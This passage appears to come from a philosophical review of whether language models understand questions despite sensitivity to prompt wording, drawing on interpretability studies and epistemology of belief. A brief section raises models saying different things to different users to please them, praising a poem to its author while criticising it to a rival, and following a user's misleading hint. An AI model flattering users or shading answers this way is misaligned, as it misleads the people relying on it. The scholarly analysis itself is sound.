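The form of a prompt can also affect whether a model recalls a fact or copies from the prompt. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), prompts stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again for the model to complete. Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, tended to copy the falsehood. When the researchers turned the incomplete sentence into a question, the true answer scored higher than the false one on average. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive to the change. But a user who states a falsehood and repeats it may well want the model to treat it as true, so it isn't clear that copying was the worse response.

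These examples might be exceptions, or models might generally use different mechanisms for different wordings. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that two small, old models used different circuits for the same task when the sentences followed different templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into two groups that shared almost no connections.

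The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one variant of a task often fails to account for a model's behaviour on another, including in Qwen2.5-7B. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examined how Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate texts, found that rewording the instruction changed the circuit only about as much as drawing a new sample of texts did. Renaming the labels in the prompt's layout changed it more. Since a new sample leaves the instruction unchanged, much of the apparent difference between circuits may come from the method of finding them.

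Wording may also affect how strongly a shared mechanism operates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied 17 simple tasks, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The model could be four times as accurate at giving the opposites of the same words with one prompt as with another. Yet prompts that gave an instruction and prompts that gave only examples shared, on average, 73% of the attention heads whose output describes the task. One such head produced words like "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list that pairs other countries with their capitals.

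The researchers then copied the average activity of these heads into the bare prompt "Japan:". Activity from either kind of prompt made the model more likely to name the capital, but activity from prompts about currencies did not. The two kinds of prompt had the same effect despite very different wording, so this is close to the test the previous section proposed for separating form from meaning. The result is hard to explain if the heads respond only to templates.

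Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the shared heads more weakly, and boosting the heads corrected some of these answers. Sometimes a competing task also interfered. After the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a film car, when the intended answer was its maker, Dodge. A person might do the same, because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. The shared heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the explanation.

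Models also fail in different ways. For each model it tested, *Fragile Reasoning* took 60 word problems that the model had solved in their original form but got wrong when the names or the number format changed. The researchers copied activity from the original problem into the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer to 43 of the problems for Llama-3-8B, but to only three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral and Qwen, the confusion seems to be spread across the network rather than caused by a single shallow mechanism.

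In models with up to about 12 billion parameters, researchers have observed that a prompt's form can change which mechanisms operate, or how strongly. It is still conjecture that this explains most of the brittleness of today's much larger models. It is also conjecture that when a model fails, it usually has a mechanism good enough to count as understanding, but other mechanisms outweigh it.

### Access to information

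Philosophers have described people who can answer a question in one form but not in another, and their descriptions don't rely on any theory of how the brain does this. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. He can immediately say that she is the person in 23-H if someone asks how he knows her, but he can't come up with her name if someone asks who lives in 23-H.

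It is hard to say whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because if he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify the conditions under which information is available to him. They do this with an access table, which lists kinds of situation and the information immediately available in each.

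They don't discuss language models, but the idea is easy to apply to one. Part of an access table for Llama-3.2-3B might look like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Counting ten repeated words with commas between them | The word appears 10 times |
| Counting ten repeated words with spaces between them | The word appears 14 times |

Unlike Jack, who can't come up with an answer, the model gives a wrong one. It is more like a witness in another of Elga and Rayo's examples, who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Calling her confused about the beard is true but incomplete, because it would also be true of a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one. Calling a model "brittle" is incomplete in the same way, because the word applies equally to a model that miscounts with spaces and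 to one that miscounts with commas. GPT-5's trouble with reversed questions about facts it has stored is closer to Jack's problem.

An access table explains behaviour only if its rows are fairly broad. Elga and Rayo want them narrow enough to capture what a person is disposed to do, but broad enough to describe it systematically. A row for repeated words with spaces between them is reasonably broad. But Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered that a set of card suits contains "East" when two of the suits swapped places, and a row for that one prompt would only restate the error. Fragmentation is therefore a better account of failures that follow a pattern than of isolated ones, which look more like slips. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers models of this kind a promising way to represent people who overlook what follows from their own knowledge, but also a crude simplification.

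Access tables also don't specify why rows differ. Two rows might depend on separate circuits, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest, or on shared attention heads that are more active in one situation than in the other. Someone can therefore accept that a model's information is fragmented without accepting Beckmann and Queloz's account of its mechanisms.

Elga and Rayo's view of belief counts against saying that a model understands a question under one wording and not under another. They deny that having information available in one situation is enough for believing it. In their view, a person believes something if her access table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone with that belief.

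*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) treats competence in the same way. The logician Gottlob Frege understood the system he had invented, although he didn't notice its contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it. Each obvious step towards the contradiction was available to Frege in some situation, but the steps were not all available together in any situation.

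If understanding is similar, neither a single failure nor a single success settles whether a model understands something. This supports the claim that a model understands when it answers nearly every wording correctly. It supports the sceptic when a model succeeds only with one carefully chosen prompt, because most of the model's access table then predicts failure.

### The objection from unity

A critic can reply that a patchwork is the opposite of understanding. If understanding means grasping how things fit together, a system with a separate trick for each wording has missed an important connection, which is that the wordings mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence. They informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person can handle with one procedure, so a model that needs several has learned a needlessly long description of something simple.

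This objection is weak if the patches are different subjects, since nobody expects a single mechanism to explain understanding of both chess and algebra. Unity within a subject doesn't require a single mechanism either. The toy model calculated on five circles, but it combined the results into an answer more reliable than any one circle could give. The objection is much stronger when the parts work against each other, as they seem to when spaces between words trigger a habit that makes the model miscount.

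Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this. They think that people can override their rules of thumb and tend to look for a few principles that unify many facts, whereas language models don't look for such principles. Good answers alone don't reveal whether a model used a principle or many shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have some understanding but don't deserve the trust we give to better unified minds. A critic who thinks that understanding just is such unity will say that the two have found only some of its ingredients.

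But this critic may be asking for more unity than people have. Jack and the witness are hardly unusual, and readers who don't notice that a question puts Moses on the Ark also fail to connect the question with what they know. Elga and Rayo hold that rational people should often think in ways that make their minds more unified, but they don't require those minds to be unified already. In their example, Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson has to decide whether to bet on a complicated logical formula. At first he thinks the formula may well be true. He then works through it part by part, and what he learns at each step stays available to him, until he sees that it is a contradiction and declines the bet.

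Language models do something similar when they reason before answering and so recover facts they couldn't recall directly. However, Watson keeps what he has worked out. A model's reasoning doesn't normally change the network, so the same wording can cause the same mistake in the next conversation.

One could test for unity by putting two wordings that a model answers differently into a single prompt, without hinting at which answer is right. Jack would see that his two questions concern the same fact. If the model also recognised that its questions were equivalent and settled on the right answer, it would have made the connection that the critic says is missing. If it gave both answers again and saw no conflict, it would be hard to maintain that it had understood the question in either form.

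## Understanding as a matter of degree

A critic who finds too little unity in a language model need not conclude that it understands nothing. It may understand to a low degree, as Searle understood German less well than French. Brittleness would then reduce the model's understanding without removing it. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) says that everyone in the debate accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but nobody has come close to a detailed account of them. Such an account is difficult because understanding can improve in several ways, and a model may be good in one way and poor in another.

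### What can vary

Understanding varies most simply in breadth, or how much of a subject someone has taken in. It also varies in depth, or how well the pieces connect. Kelp imagines a man who knows four facts: a sample turned blue litmus paper red, only acids do this, the sample is an acid, and the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. He has all the relevant knowledge but understands very little, because he heard each fact in a different language and hasn't yet put them together. A model that can use each fact only when it is worded one way would be in much the same position.

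Accuracy also varies, and philosophers disagree about how much of it understanding requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains that Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs about peripheral matters but not central ones. Catherine Elgin allows some false central beliefs too. A seven-year-old who thinks that people descended from apes is wrong about a central point, since people and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Yet she understands evolution better than someone who denies that it happened. Copernicus was similarly wrong to think that the Earth's orbit is a circle, but his theory was still a great advance on Ptolemy's.

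Some people can use what they understand in a wider range of situations than others. A good mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm holds that someone who understands a system can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

It is possible to have some of these qualities without the others. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld treats accuracy and ability as separate standards for judging understanding. *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger 2019) uses three standards: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. Baumberger also requires the person to be sufficiently committed to the theory. A model that defends one theory or its rival depending on the prompt's punctuation would hardly seem committed to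 either.

Being confused by a prompt's form mainly limits the situations in which a model can use what it has learned. If the model has also failed to connect two wordings of the same question, its understanding lacks depth.

### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more detailed list. She holds that understanding why something is so requires six abilities. Here p is the fact to explain and q is the reason for it. In the example below, p is that the coffee on a table is getting colder, and q is that the coffee is hotter than the room. In the similar case, p′ is that a glass of iced tea is getting warmer, and q′ is that the tea is colder than the room.

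| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow a friend's account of why coffee cools |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Explain to a child why coffee cools |
| Infer p from q | Conclude that coffee hotter than the room will cool |
| Infer p′ from q′ | Conclude that tea colder than the room will warm up |
| Give q when told p | Say why the coffee is cooling |
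| Give q′ when told p′ | Say why the tea is warming up |

Confusion by form most clearly impairs the first ability, since following an explanation means recovering its content from another person's words. It can also interfere with the last four, which all start from information that a model has to read. Suppose that when a prompt mentions the room before the coffee, a model infers that the coffee will cool, but it doesn't when the order is reversed. The model seems able to connect q with p, but only when the information comes in a convenient form. The second ability suffers least because the model explains in its own words, although it still has to read the request.

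A model that explains the coffee correctly but gets the iced tea wrong in every wording has a different problem. It has failed to apply an idea to a new case, and changing the prompt's layout will not fix that.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills's account most naturally implies that someone who lacks any of the six abilities doesn't understand why p. But Hills accepts that people can have the abilities to different degrees. So a model that follows an explanation in most wordings may still understand it, though less well than a model that follows it in all of them. A model that can follow only the exact wording in its training data arguably lacks the first ability altogether.

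### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both average 90% accuracy on a large set of tax law questions, each asked in many wordings. Model A answers 90% of the questions correctly in every wording and always gets the other 10% wrong. Model B answers every question correctly in 90% of its wordings, and the wordings it gets wrong vary unpredictably from question to question.

If we pick four wordings of each question at random, A answers all four correctly for 90% of the questions, while B does so for only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Other ways of scoring favour B.

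| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right under all four wordings | 90% | 66% |
| Right under at least one of four wordings | 90% | 99.99% |
| Right under most of five wordings | 90% | 99% |

It is not obvious which model understands more. A tutor would probably tell A to study the topics it doesn't know and B to read the questions more carefully. B has broader knowledge, and we can recover nearly all of it by asking each question five times in different words and taking the most common answer. Rephrasing doesn't help with A. But A's answers never depend on wording, so if we mean comprehension of requests, A seems better, at least on the questions it can answer. A would therefore get higher family scores in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the two models would have equal accuracy on single tries.

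No single number can show this difference. Kelp measures a person's understanding by how far it falls short of complete and perfectly connected knowledge, but two models can fall equally short in very different ways. To rank A and B, we have to decide how much breadth matters compared with stability, and that depends on what we want to use the models for.

Some comparisons don't require such a decision. A model that answers only 80% of the questions, and each of those under only 80% of the wordings, has less breadth than both A and B and is no more stable than either. We can therefore say that it understands less than either, even if we can't say whether A understands more than B.

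### Variation due to purpose and phrasing

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose a way to measure stability separately. They say a model has a "world model", roughly a structured understanding of the world, if it gives the same distribution of answers to all prompts with the same purpose and different distributions to prompts with different purposes. Taken literally, this definition allows no exceptions. Their measure makes it a matter of degree by calculating how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from each of three sources.

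Let v be the number that a model gives as its answer, I the user's purpose, and p now the prompt that expresses it. The variance of v is then the sum of three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

Here E stands for an average. The first part measures how much the average answer changes with the purpose, for instance when someone asks about the tax on $100,000 instead of $30,000. The second measures how much it changes with the phrasing while the purpose stays the same. The third is the variation that remains when the model answers an identical prompt repeatedly. Dividing each part by the total variance gives three shares that add up to 1:

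PS + AS + MU = 1

Kunievsky and Evans call these purpose sensitivity (PS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty. They also report the ratio PS / (PS + AS), which leaves out the variation between repeated answers.

They tested five open models on 15 practical questions, such as how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. To vary the phrasing, they had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, and discard versions it judged to have changed the question's purpose. They kept the 50 most varied versions of each question, inserted three different values into each version, such as 150, 500 and 1,000 boxes, and collected 50 answers to each resulting prompt, for a total of 7,500 answers per question from each model. The shares below are averages over the 15 questions.

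| Model | Purpose | Phrasing | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 8% | 67% |

The large share of variation between repeated answers isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the questions leave room for different assumptions, such as how heavy the traffic is. The larger models responded more to purpose, but results varied greatly from question to question. When Llama 70B was asked how long a supply of the drug prednisone would last, the purpose accounted for 95% of the variation in its answers and the phrasing for under 1%. When Gemma 27B was asked how long a journey to Sydney would take, the phrasing accounted for 38% and the traveller's home city for 1%.

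### Limits of the measure

Kunievsky and Evans conclude that larger models are also slightly more sensitive to phrasing. This is true of the share of variance that phrasing accounts for, but a larger share doesn't always mean that phrasing changes the answers more. When the question was the cost of shipping boxes from San Francisco to Chicago, phrasing accounted for 9.2% of the variance for Llama 70B and 7.7% for Llama 8B. The larger model's share was higher only because its answers varied far less for other reasons. In dollars, phrasing typically moved the average answer by about $3,500 for the larger model and $8,700 for the smaller one.

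Chance also contributes to the share of variation attributed to phrasing. Each phrasing's average comes from only 50 answers, so if nearly all the variation is between repeated answers, phrasing would appear to account for about 2% of the variation even in a model that ignored it completely. This 2% is a good part of the 5% for the two smallest models.

The share for purpose depends on which purposes the researchers compare. They asked about 1,000, 7,500 and 10,000 mg of prednisone. If they had chosen 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 mg, the right answers would have barely differed from one another, and the share would have fallen close to zero without any change in the model.

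Errors in extracting numbers from the answers can also make a model seem less responsive to a prompt's meaning than it is. One question asked how many kilos a person weighing 80 kg would lose or gain in a month on 600, 2,000 or 3,500 calories a day. GPT-4o-mini extracted the numbers from Gemma 12B's answers, and presumably it sometimes picked out calories instead of kilos, because the variance was about 30 million, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilos. If so, the purpose could account for only 1% of the variation, as it did here, even if Gemma 12B had taken the diet into account.

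The measure's most important limit, which other tests of invariance share, is that it doesn't show whether answers are correct. Kunievsky and Evans intend this. In their example, a model trained only on economic data from 2020 gives consistent but outdated answers about 2023, and they would still credit it with a coherent world model. But the measure also misses worse mistakes. A model that multiplied everyone's tax by ten, or one that swapped the bills of the richest and poorest taxpayers, would have exactly the same shares as a model that got every bill right. The shares therefore measure only one dimension of understanding, the stability of a model's answers across wordings.

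### Low scores without understanding

Even if understanding comes in degrees, a score above zero does not necessarily show a little understanding. A pupil who guesses on a test with four options per question will get about 25% right without understanding a quarter of the subject.

In a more elaborate example from Kelp, a woman invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the ocean. She can draw inferences from the story, adapt it and correct small errors in it, all abilities that usually go with understanding. According to Kelp, the story does not improve her understanding of elephants, even if by coincidence it is true.

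So a model that answers 66% of questions correctly under all four wordings may understand the whole subject and sometimes misread a question, as B seems to, or it may have stock answers that happen to fit many of the prompts. A defender who calls the score a degree of understanding needs evidence that the successes come from some grasp of the subject.

Hills's list suggests which abilities to test. If a model can usually say why coffee cools, rephrase the explanation and apply the idea to iced tea, its imperfect scores plausibly reflect a moderate degree of understanding. If it always gives the stock explanation but can do nothing else on the list, its high score on that question is little evidence of even slight understanding. Studies of a model's mechanisms can also help, for instance by showing which of the three tiers in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*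 its successes depend on.

### Who sets the threshold

A critic can also accept that understanding comes in degrees and still hold that a system below some minimum doesn't understand. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2023) describes a threshold of minimal understanding, above which understanding can always improve. Kvanvig's rule against false central beliefs sets a threshold for accuracy. It has the advantage of excluding coherent delusions that have nothing to do with the facts. But it denies understanding to someone who knows a vast subject and is wrong about one central point.

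Kelp proposes a threshold for understanding that depends on the conversation. When people say that someone understands a subject, they have some task in mind, and what they say is true if the person knows enough to be sufficiently likely to succeed at it. When they are talking about small children, the task may be just a few easy multiple-choice questions. In an example Kelp takes from Wilkenfeld, primary school teachers can truly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee choosing a professor of geography would have to deny it. The philosopher J. Adam Carter replies that more demanding circumstances are a reason to attribute less understanding, not to deny it altogether.

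On Kelp's proposal, which of two models understands can depend on the task. Suppose the staff of a tax office tend to phrase the same question in four different ways, and need a model to be right under all four wordings on at least 80% of questions. Model A passes with 90% and model B fails with 66%. A researcher who can rephrase each question five times and take the most common answer might require that answer to be right on 95% of questions. Only B meets that standard, and neither the tax office nor the researcher is mistaken.

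Kelp adds that understanding should be judged by how someone would do with the necessary skills and in favourable conditions, since a dyslexic student may understand a subject but fail every test of it. A defender could argue that if being confused by layout is like dyslexia, it doesn't count against a model's understanding of tax law. It would still count against the model's comprehension of requests.

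Other philosophers doubt that understanding requires much reliability. Duncan Pritchard imagines a woman who asks a fire officer why her house burned down and gets the right explanation. Without her knowing it, everyone else nearby is an impostor dressed as a fire officer, who would have told her something false. In Pritchard's view, she understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why, because she could so easily have gone wrong. A defender of language models might likewise say that a model understands a question when it happens to receive one of the few wordings it can handle. But the impostors would have given the woman false information, whereas the other wordings express the same question, so the model's failure on them would come from a weakness of its own.

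A sceptic can always choose a demanding test. If one slip in a thousand rules out understanding, a given model may understand nothing, but by that standard almost no person understands anything either. Many models will pass an easier test. To deny that these models understand anything, the sceptic has to argue that understanding requires something that no amount of reliability can supply.

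## Understanding of a different kind from the human one

Sceptics and defenders usually argue about whether, or how far, a model understands as people do. Some philosophers and scientists instead attribute something different to the model, such as a state with some of the functions of belief, or a way of understanding that people lack. Several of these proposals are about belief, but they also bear on understanding, because understanding a request requires at least taking it to be a request for one thing and not another.

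Suppose someone asks a model how long a tank takes to empty if it holds 120 litres and loses 8 litres a minute. She asks in four wordings, each in a new conversation. The model correctly answers 15 minutes to a plain version, to one that gives the rate before the volume, and to a note from a farmer. When the question comes before the numbers, it answers 16. If we know nothing else, and start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of a right answer to a fifth wording:

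(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3

A position has some predictive value here if it tells us when to expect better or worse than that.

### Quasi-beliefs

According to interpretivism, a system believes something if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Most philosophers think belief takes more than this. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers applies the interpretivist's definition to a new term, "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour as believing that p, whether or not it really does. A programmer can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which library it will call, without settling whether machines have beliefs.

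Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the flat has a certain shape. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretivism might imply that even thermometers have beliefs. A sceptic can therefore grant that the model quasi-believes the tank holds 120 litres without conceding that it understands anything. Congdon rightly objects that we must eventually find out whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but Chalmers introduced the term to postpone that question.

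A more direct objection is that a model's behaviour is too unstable to interpret even in this undemanding way. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a consistent core of behaviour. He thinks that a model lacks quasi-beliefs where it is inconsistent, but that current models are consistent enough to have many.

The size of that core can be measured, at least roughly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments. In Werewolf, for example, the model read what one player knew and had to judge whether another player was secretly the werewolf. Each model received 16 separate prompts per case, three for judging how probable something was and 13 for making a decision, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet.

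Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers and represented the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each prompt. They required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If the assumption is right, an observer can infer z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

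For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. The results are good evidence for Chalmers's consistent core in the strongest models, though the prompts asked for different decisions and were not rewordings of one problem.

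The method also allows for a good deal of sensitivity to wording. A bet that gains two points if the player is the werewolf, and loses one if not, is worth taking on average whenever the probability is above 1/3. If a model puts the probability at 50% but declines the bet, its answers seem to conflict, unless it is just being cautious. But if it always declines at 50% and accepts at 80%, a single number still predicts what it will do. The weaker models often needed more confidence to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently, while GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest tested, mostly did not. So a model can be confused by form and still have quasi-beliefs, as long as the confusion is regular.

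### What "quasi" leaves out

Another rejoinder is that the prefix "quasi" makes it easy to overlook how a model's state differs from belief. One critic compares it to calling rationalisation "quasi-rationality", as though inventing reasons after the fact were a slightly weaker form of reasoning. Someone who believes that a tank empties in 15 minutes will usually be surprised to hear 16 and will plan accordingly. If we hear that a model quasi-believes the same thing, we may expect the same surprise and planning from it, including whichever of these it lacks.

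Chalmers's definition doesn't justify those expectations, and he could avoid the problem by stating which behaviour an interpretation covers. But a narrower interpretation is less useful for predicting how the model will respond to new wordings. If we say the model quasi-believes that the tank empties in 15 minutes, we have some idea of what it will do with a fifth wording. We have much less idea if we say it quasi-believes this when the numbers come first, and a list of the three wordings it got right gives us no basis for a prediction.

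Congdon offers a different example of instability, in which a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" when a user tells it to play a villain. Congdon takes this to show that they are predictions tied to a context and not psychological states. This is weak evidence, because an actor's words also change with the part while his beliefs stay the same. The instruction also changes the request, so a model that follows it is responding to meaning. The wrong answer about the tank is better evidence for Congdon's view, since nothing in the request had changed.

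We also can't distinguish a believer from a good imitator by interpretation. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on machine consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a special problem for language models. When an animal behaves as if in pain, nobody supposes that it learned this by copying others in pain, but developers train language models to reproduce human conversation. Imitation is a strong rival explanation for a model's reports of suffering, but a weaker one for its correct answers to new arithmetic problems, because reliably imitating someone who gets new sums right requires some way of getting them right.

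### A new agent in every conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether models have real beliefs and desires, so they cannot set instability aside as easily. They argue that models have internal states that represent the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and a small change in a question can make a model behave very differently. They call this "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and sketch two replies.

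One possibility is that each conversation produces a different agent. An agent playing chess with a user, for example, wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote in an earlier conversation. Each agent behaves consistently enough for us to explain its actions by its beliefs and desires, even though the model as a whole does not.

This makes consistency too easy. By the same reasoning, a man who contradicts himself from one day to the next could be counted as two consistent men. In the tank example, the reply implies that there are three agents that can do the sum and a fourth that can't, though all four run on the same network and received the same request.

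An experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests that separate conversations with a model are only partly like separate believers. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written, and to that extent the conversations behaved like separate believers. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, which would be a coincidence if the believers had nothing in common.

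Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that the instability is only apparent. A model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people in pursuit of it. Changing outputs would then be a sign of lying rather than a lack of beliefs. This could explain why a model praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a rival, and why DeepSeek R1 followed the user's hint and answered 175. It doesn't explain the tank example, because a user who puts the question first wants the right answer as much as any other user.

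Coding agents provide better evidence of stability. They divide a task into steps, write and test code across many files, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting the program to work and believing that a certain file contains the error. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for representations is strong, but that the evidence for beliefs and desires is not decisive, because the user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and a model's training may conflict with its instructions.

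### Undemanding mental states

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are right. Modest inflationists allow attributions of states that have few requirements, such as knowledge, belief and desire, but urge caution about consciousness, moral agency and other states that may require a highly integrated mind.

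Their argument starts from the fact that people readily describe chatbots as knowing or wanting things. They treat this as evidence, which science could overturn, about what our words for mental states cover. Biologists correct ordinary usage when they say that kelp is not a plant, but they still rely on it as a guide to the group that the word "plant" was meant to pick out. Someone who says all talk of a chatbot's beliefs is mistaken therefore has to explain why so many people make the mistake.

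The undemanding account of belief comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On his account, to believe that p is to have an internal state that represents p and has the effects a belief should have, such as combining with desires to produce action. Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim that this is the whole truth about human belief, which leads to an objection they raise themselves. If the account may be false, it is unclear why a model that satisfies it should count as having beliefs. If "belief" here just means whatever satisfies the account, it is trivial that such a model has beliefs.

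Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Fodor's account picks out a real kind of mental state, which they call F-belief, even if human belief involves more. A model with F-beliefs would then have something in common with people that stipulation alone could not give it. This reply avoids triviality only if F-belief is in fact a kind of mental state. A critic can accept that the model has internal states with the right effects but deny that those states are mental. Grzankowski and colleagues assert that they are mental without much argument, so the dispute about understanding may simply become a dispute about the word "mental".

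Their position has an advantage over quasi-belief, since it makes a claim about what happens inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers himself argues that we need to identify the attitudes of AI systems, such as their beliefs and goals, to understand what they do. This has proved difficult so far. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so they had probably picked up some superficial sign of truth. The probes' failure doesn't show that the models lack F-beliefs, but it means nobody can yet confirm F-beliefs in this way.

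Grzankowski and colleagues also leave it unclear whether understanding is an undemanding mental state. Understanding a request might be, since it could consist of forming an internal state with the right content. Grasping how a whole subject fits together sounds more like the states that require an integrated mind. A modest inflationist could therefore say that the model understood three of the questions about the tank and remain cautious about whether it understands rates of flow.

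### Neither believing nor not believing

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that there is no fact of the matter about whether our existing concepts apply to language models. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed a similar idea about people, which he calls in-between believing. Suppose a man is gradually forgetting that his old roommate's surname was Guericke. He would pick the name out of a list but can't recall it when someone asks. It seems wrong to say either that he believes the name is Guericke or that he doesn't.

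Schwitzgebel explains such cases by treating belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone with nearly all of these dispositions has the belief, someone with hardly any does not, and many people fall in between. Once we have listed what the man would do and experience in various situations, there is no hidden fact about whether he really believes it. *And How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* calls this view superficialism, because it makes belief depend on behaviour and conscious experience rather than on deep facts about architecture. The paper suggests that, judged by behaviour, language models may soon have beliefs or may already have them.

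In-between belief need not be a matter of degree. The man with the fading memory is in between, and so is a woman who says she trusts her brother but always counts the change he gives her, yet it would be odd to ask which of them believes more. In-between belief also differs from fragmentation, which adds an account of where each piece of information is available.

An obvious objection is that the term "in between" is uninformative, because we have to list the dispositions before we can apply it and hardly need it afterwards. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he thinks there is nothing more to discover once the dispositions are listed. A follower of Fodor will disagree, because researchers might find an internal state that represented the right answer and had the right effects in all four conversations, while some other process garbled the last reply. The follower would then say that the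 model believed the right answer all along.

One wrong answer in four is also poor evidence of a mixed disposition. The model may answer correctly nine times in ten whatever the wording, and have made this one mistake by chance. We could test this by giving the model each wording twenty times. If it keeps failing only when the question comes first, its dispositions are split in the way Schwitzgebel describes.

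If belief partly consists of dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, a model without experiences lacks that part of belief, even if it responds correctly to every wording of a question. The model might then be at best in between believing and not believing, for a reason other than brittleness.

### Several modes of understanding

All these positions start from a human state and then weaken it or leave part of it open. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, just as different species are adapted to different environments. The field was almost evenly split at the time. In a survey that year, 51% of 480 researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

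In Mitchell and Krakauer's account, people understand through concepts, which they organise into compact models of cause and effect. For example, astronomers moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity, a simpler theory that explained more. Language models instead draw on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. Researchers usually call such correlations "shortcuts" when they produce right answers. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether that word will still make sense if the correlations do everything human understanding does, or more.

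Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, and has to decide whether it fits with "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The language model BERT did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group removed this clue from the test, BERT did little better than guessing. By contrast, Mitchell and Krakauer also cite AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both do better than people at their tasks, and they may do so through a kind of intuition that is alien to us.

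They expect statistical models to do better on problems that require vast recorded knowledge, and people to do better when data is scarce but the causal mechanism is clear. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis only partly fits this expectation. There were no solved examples to draw on, but its enormous length makes it a good example of success without the compactness they associate with human understanding.

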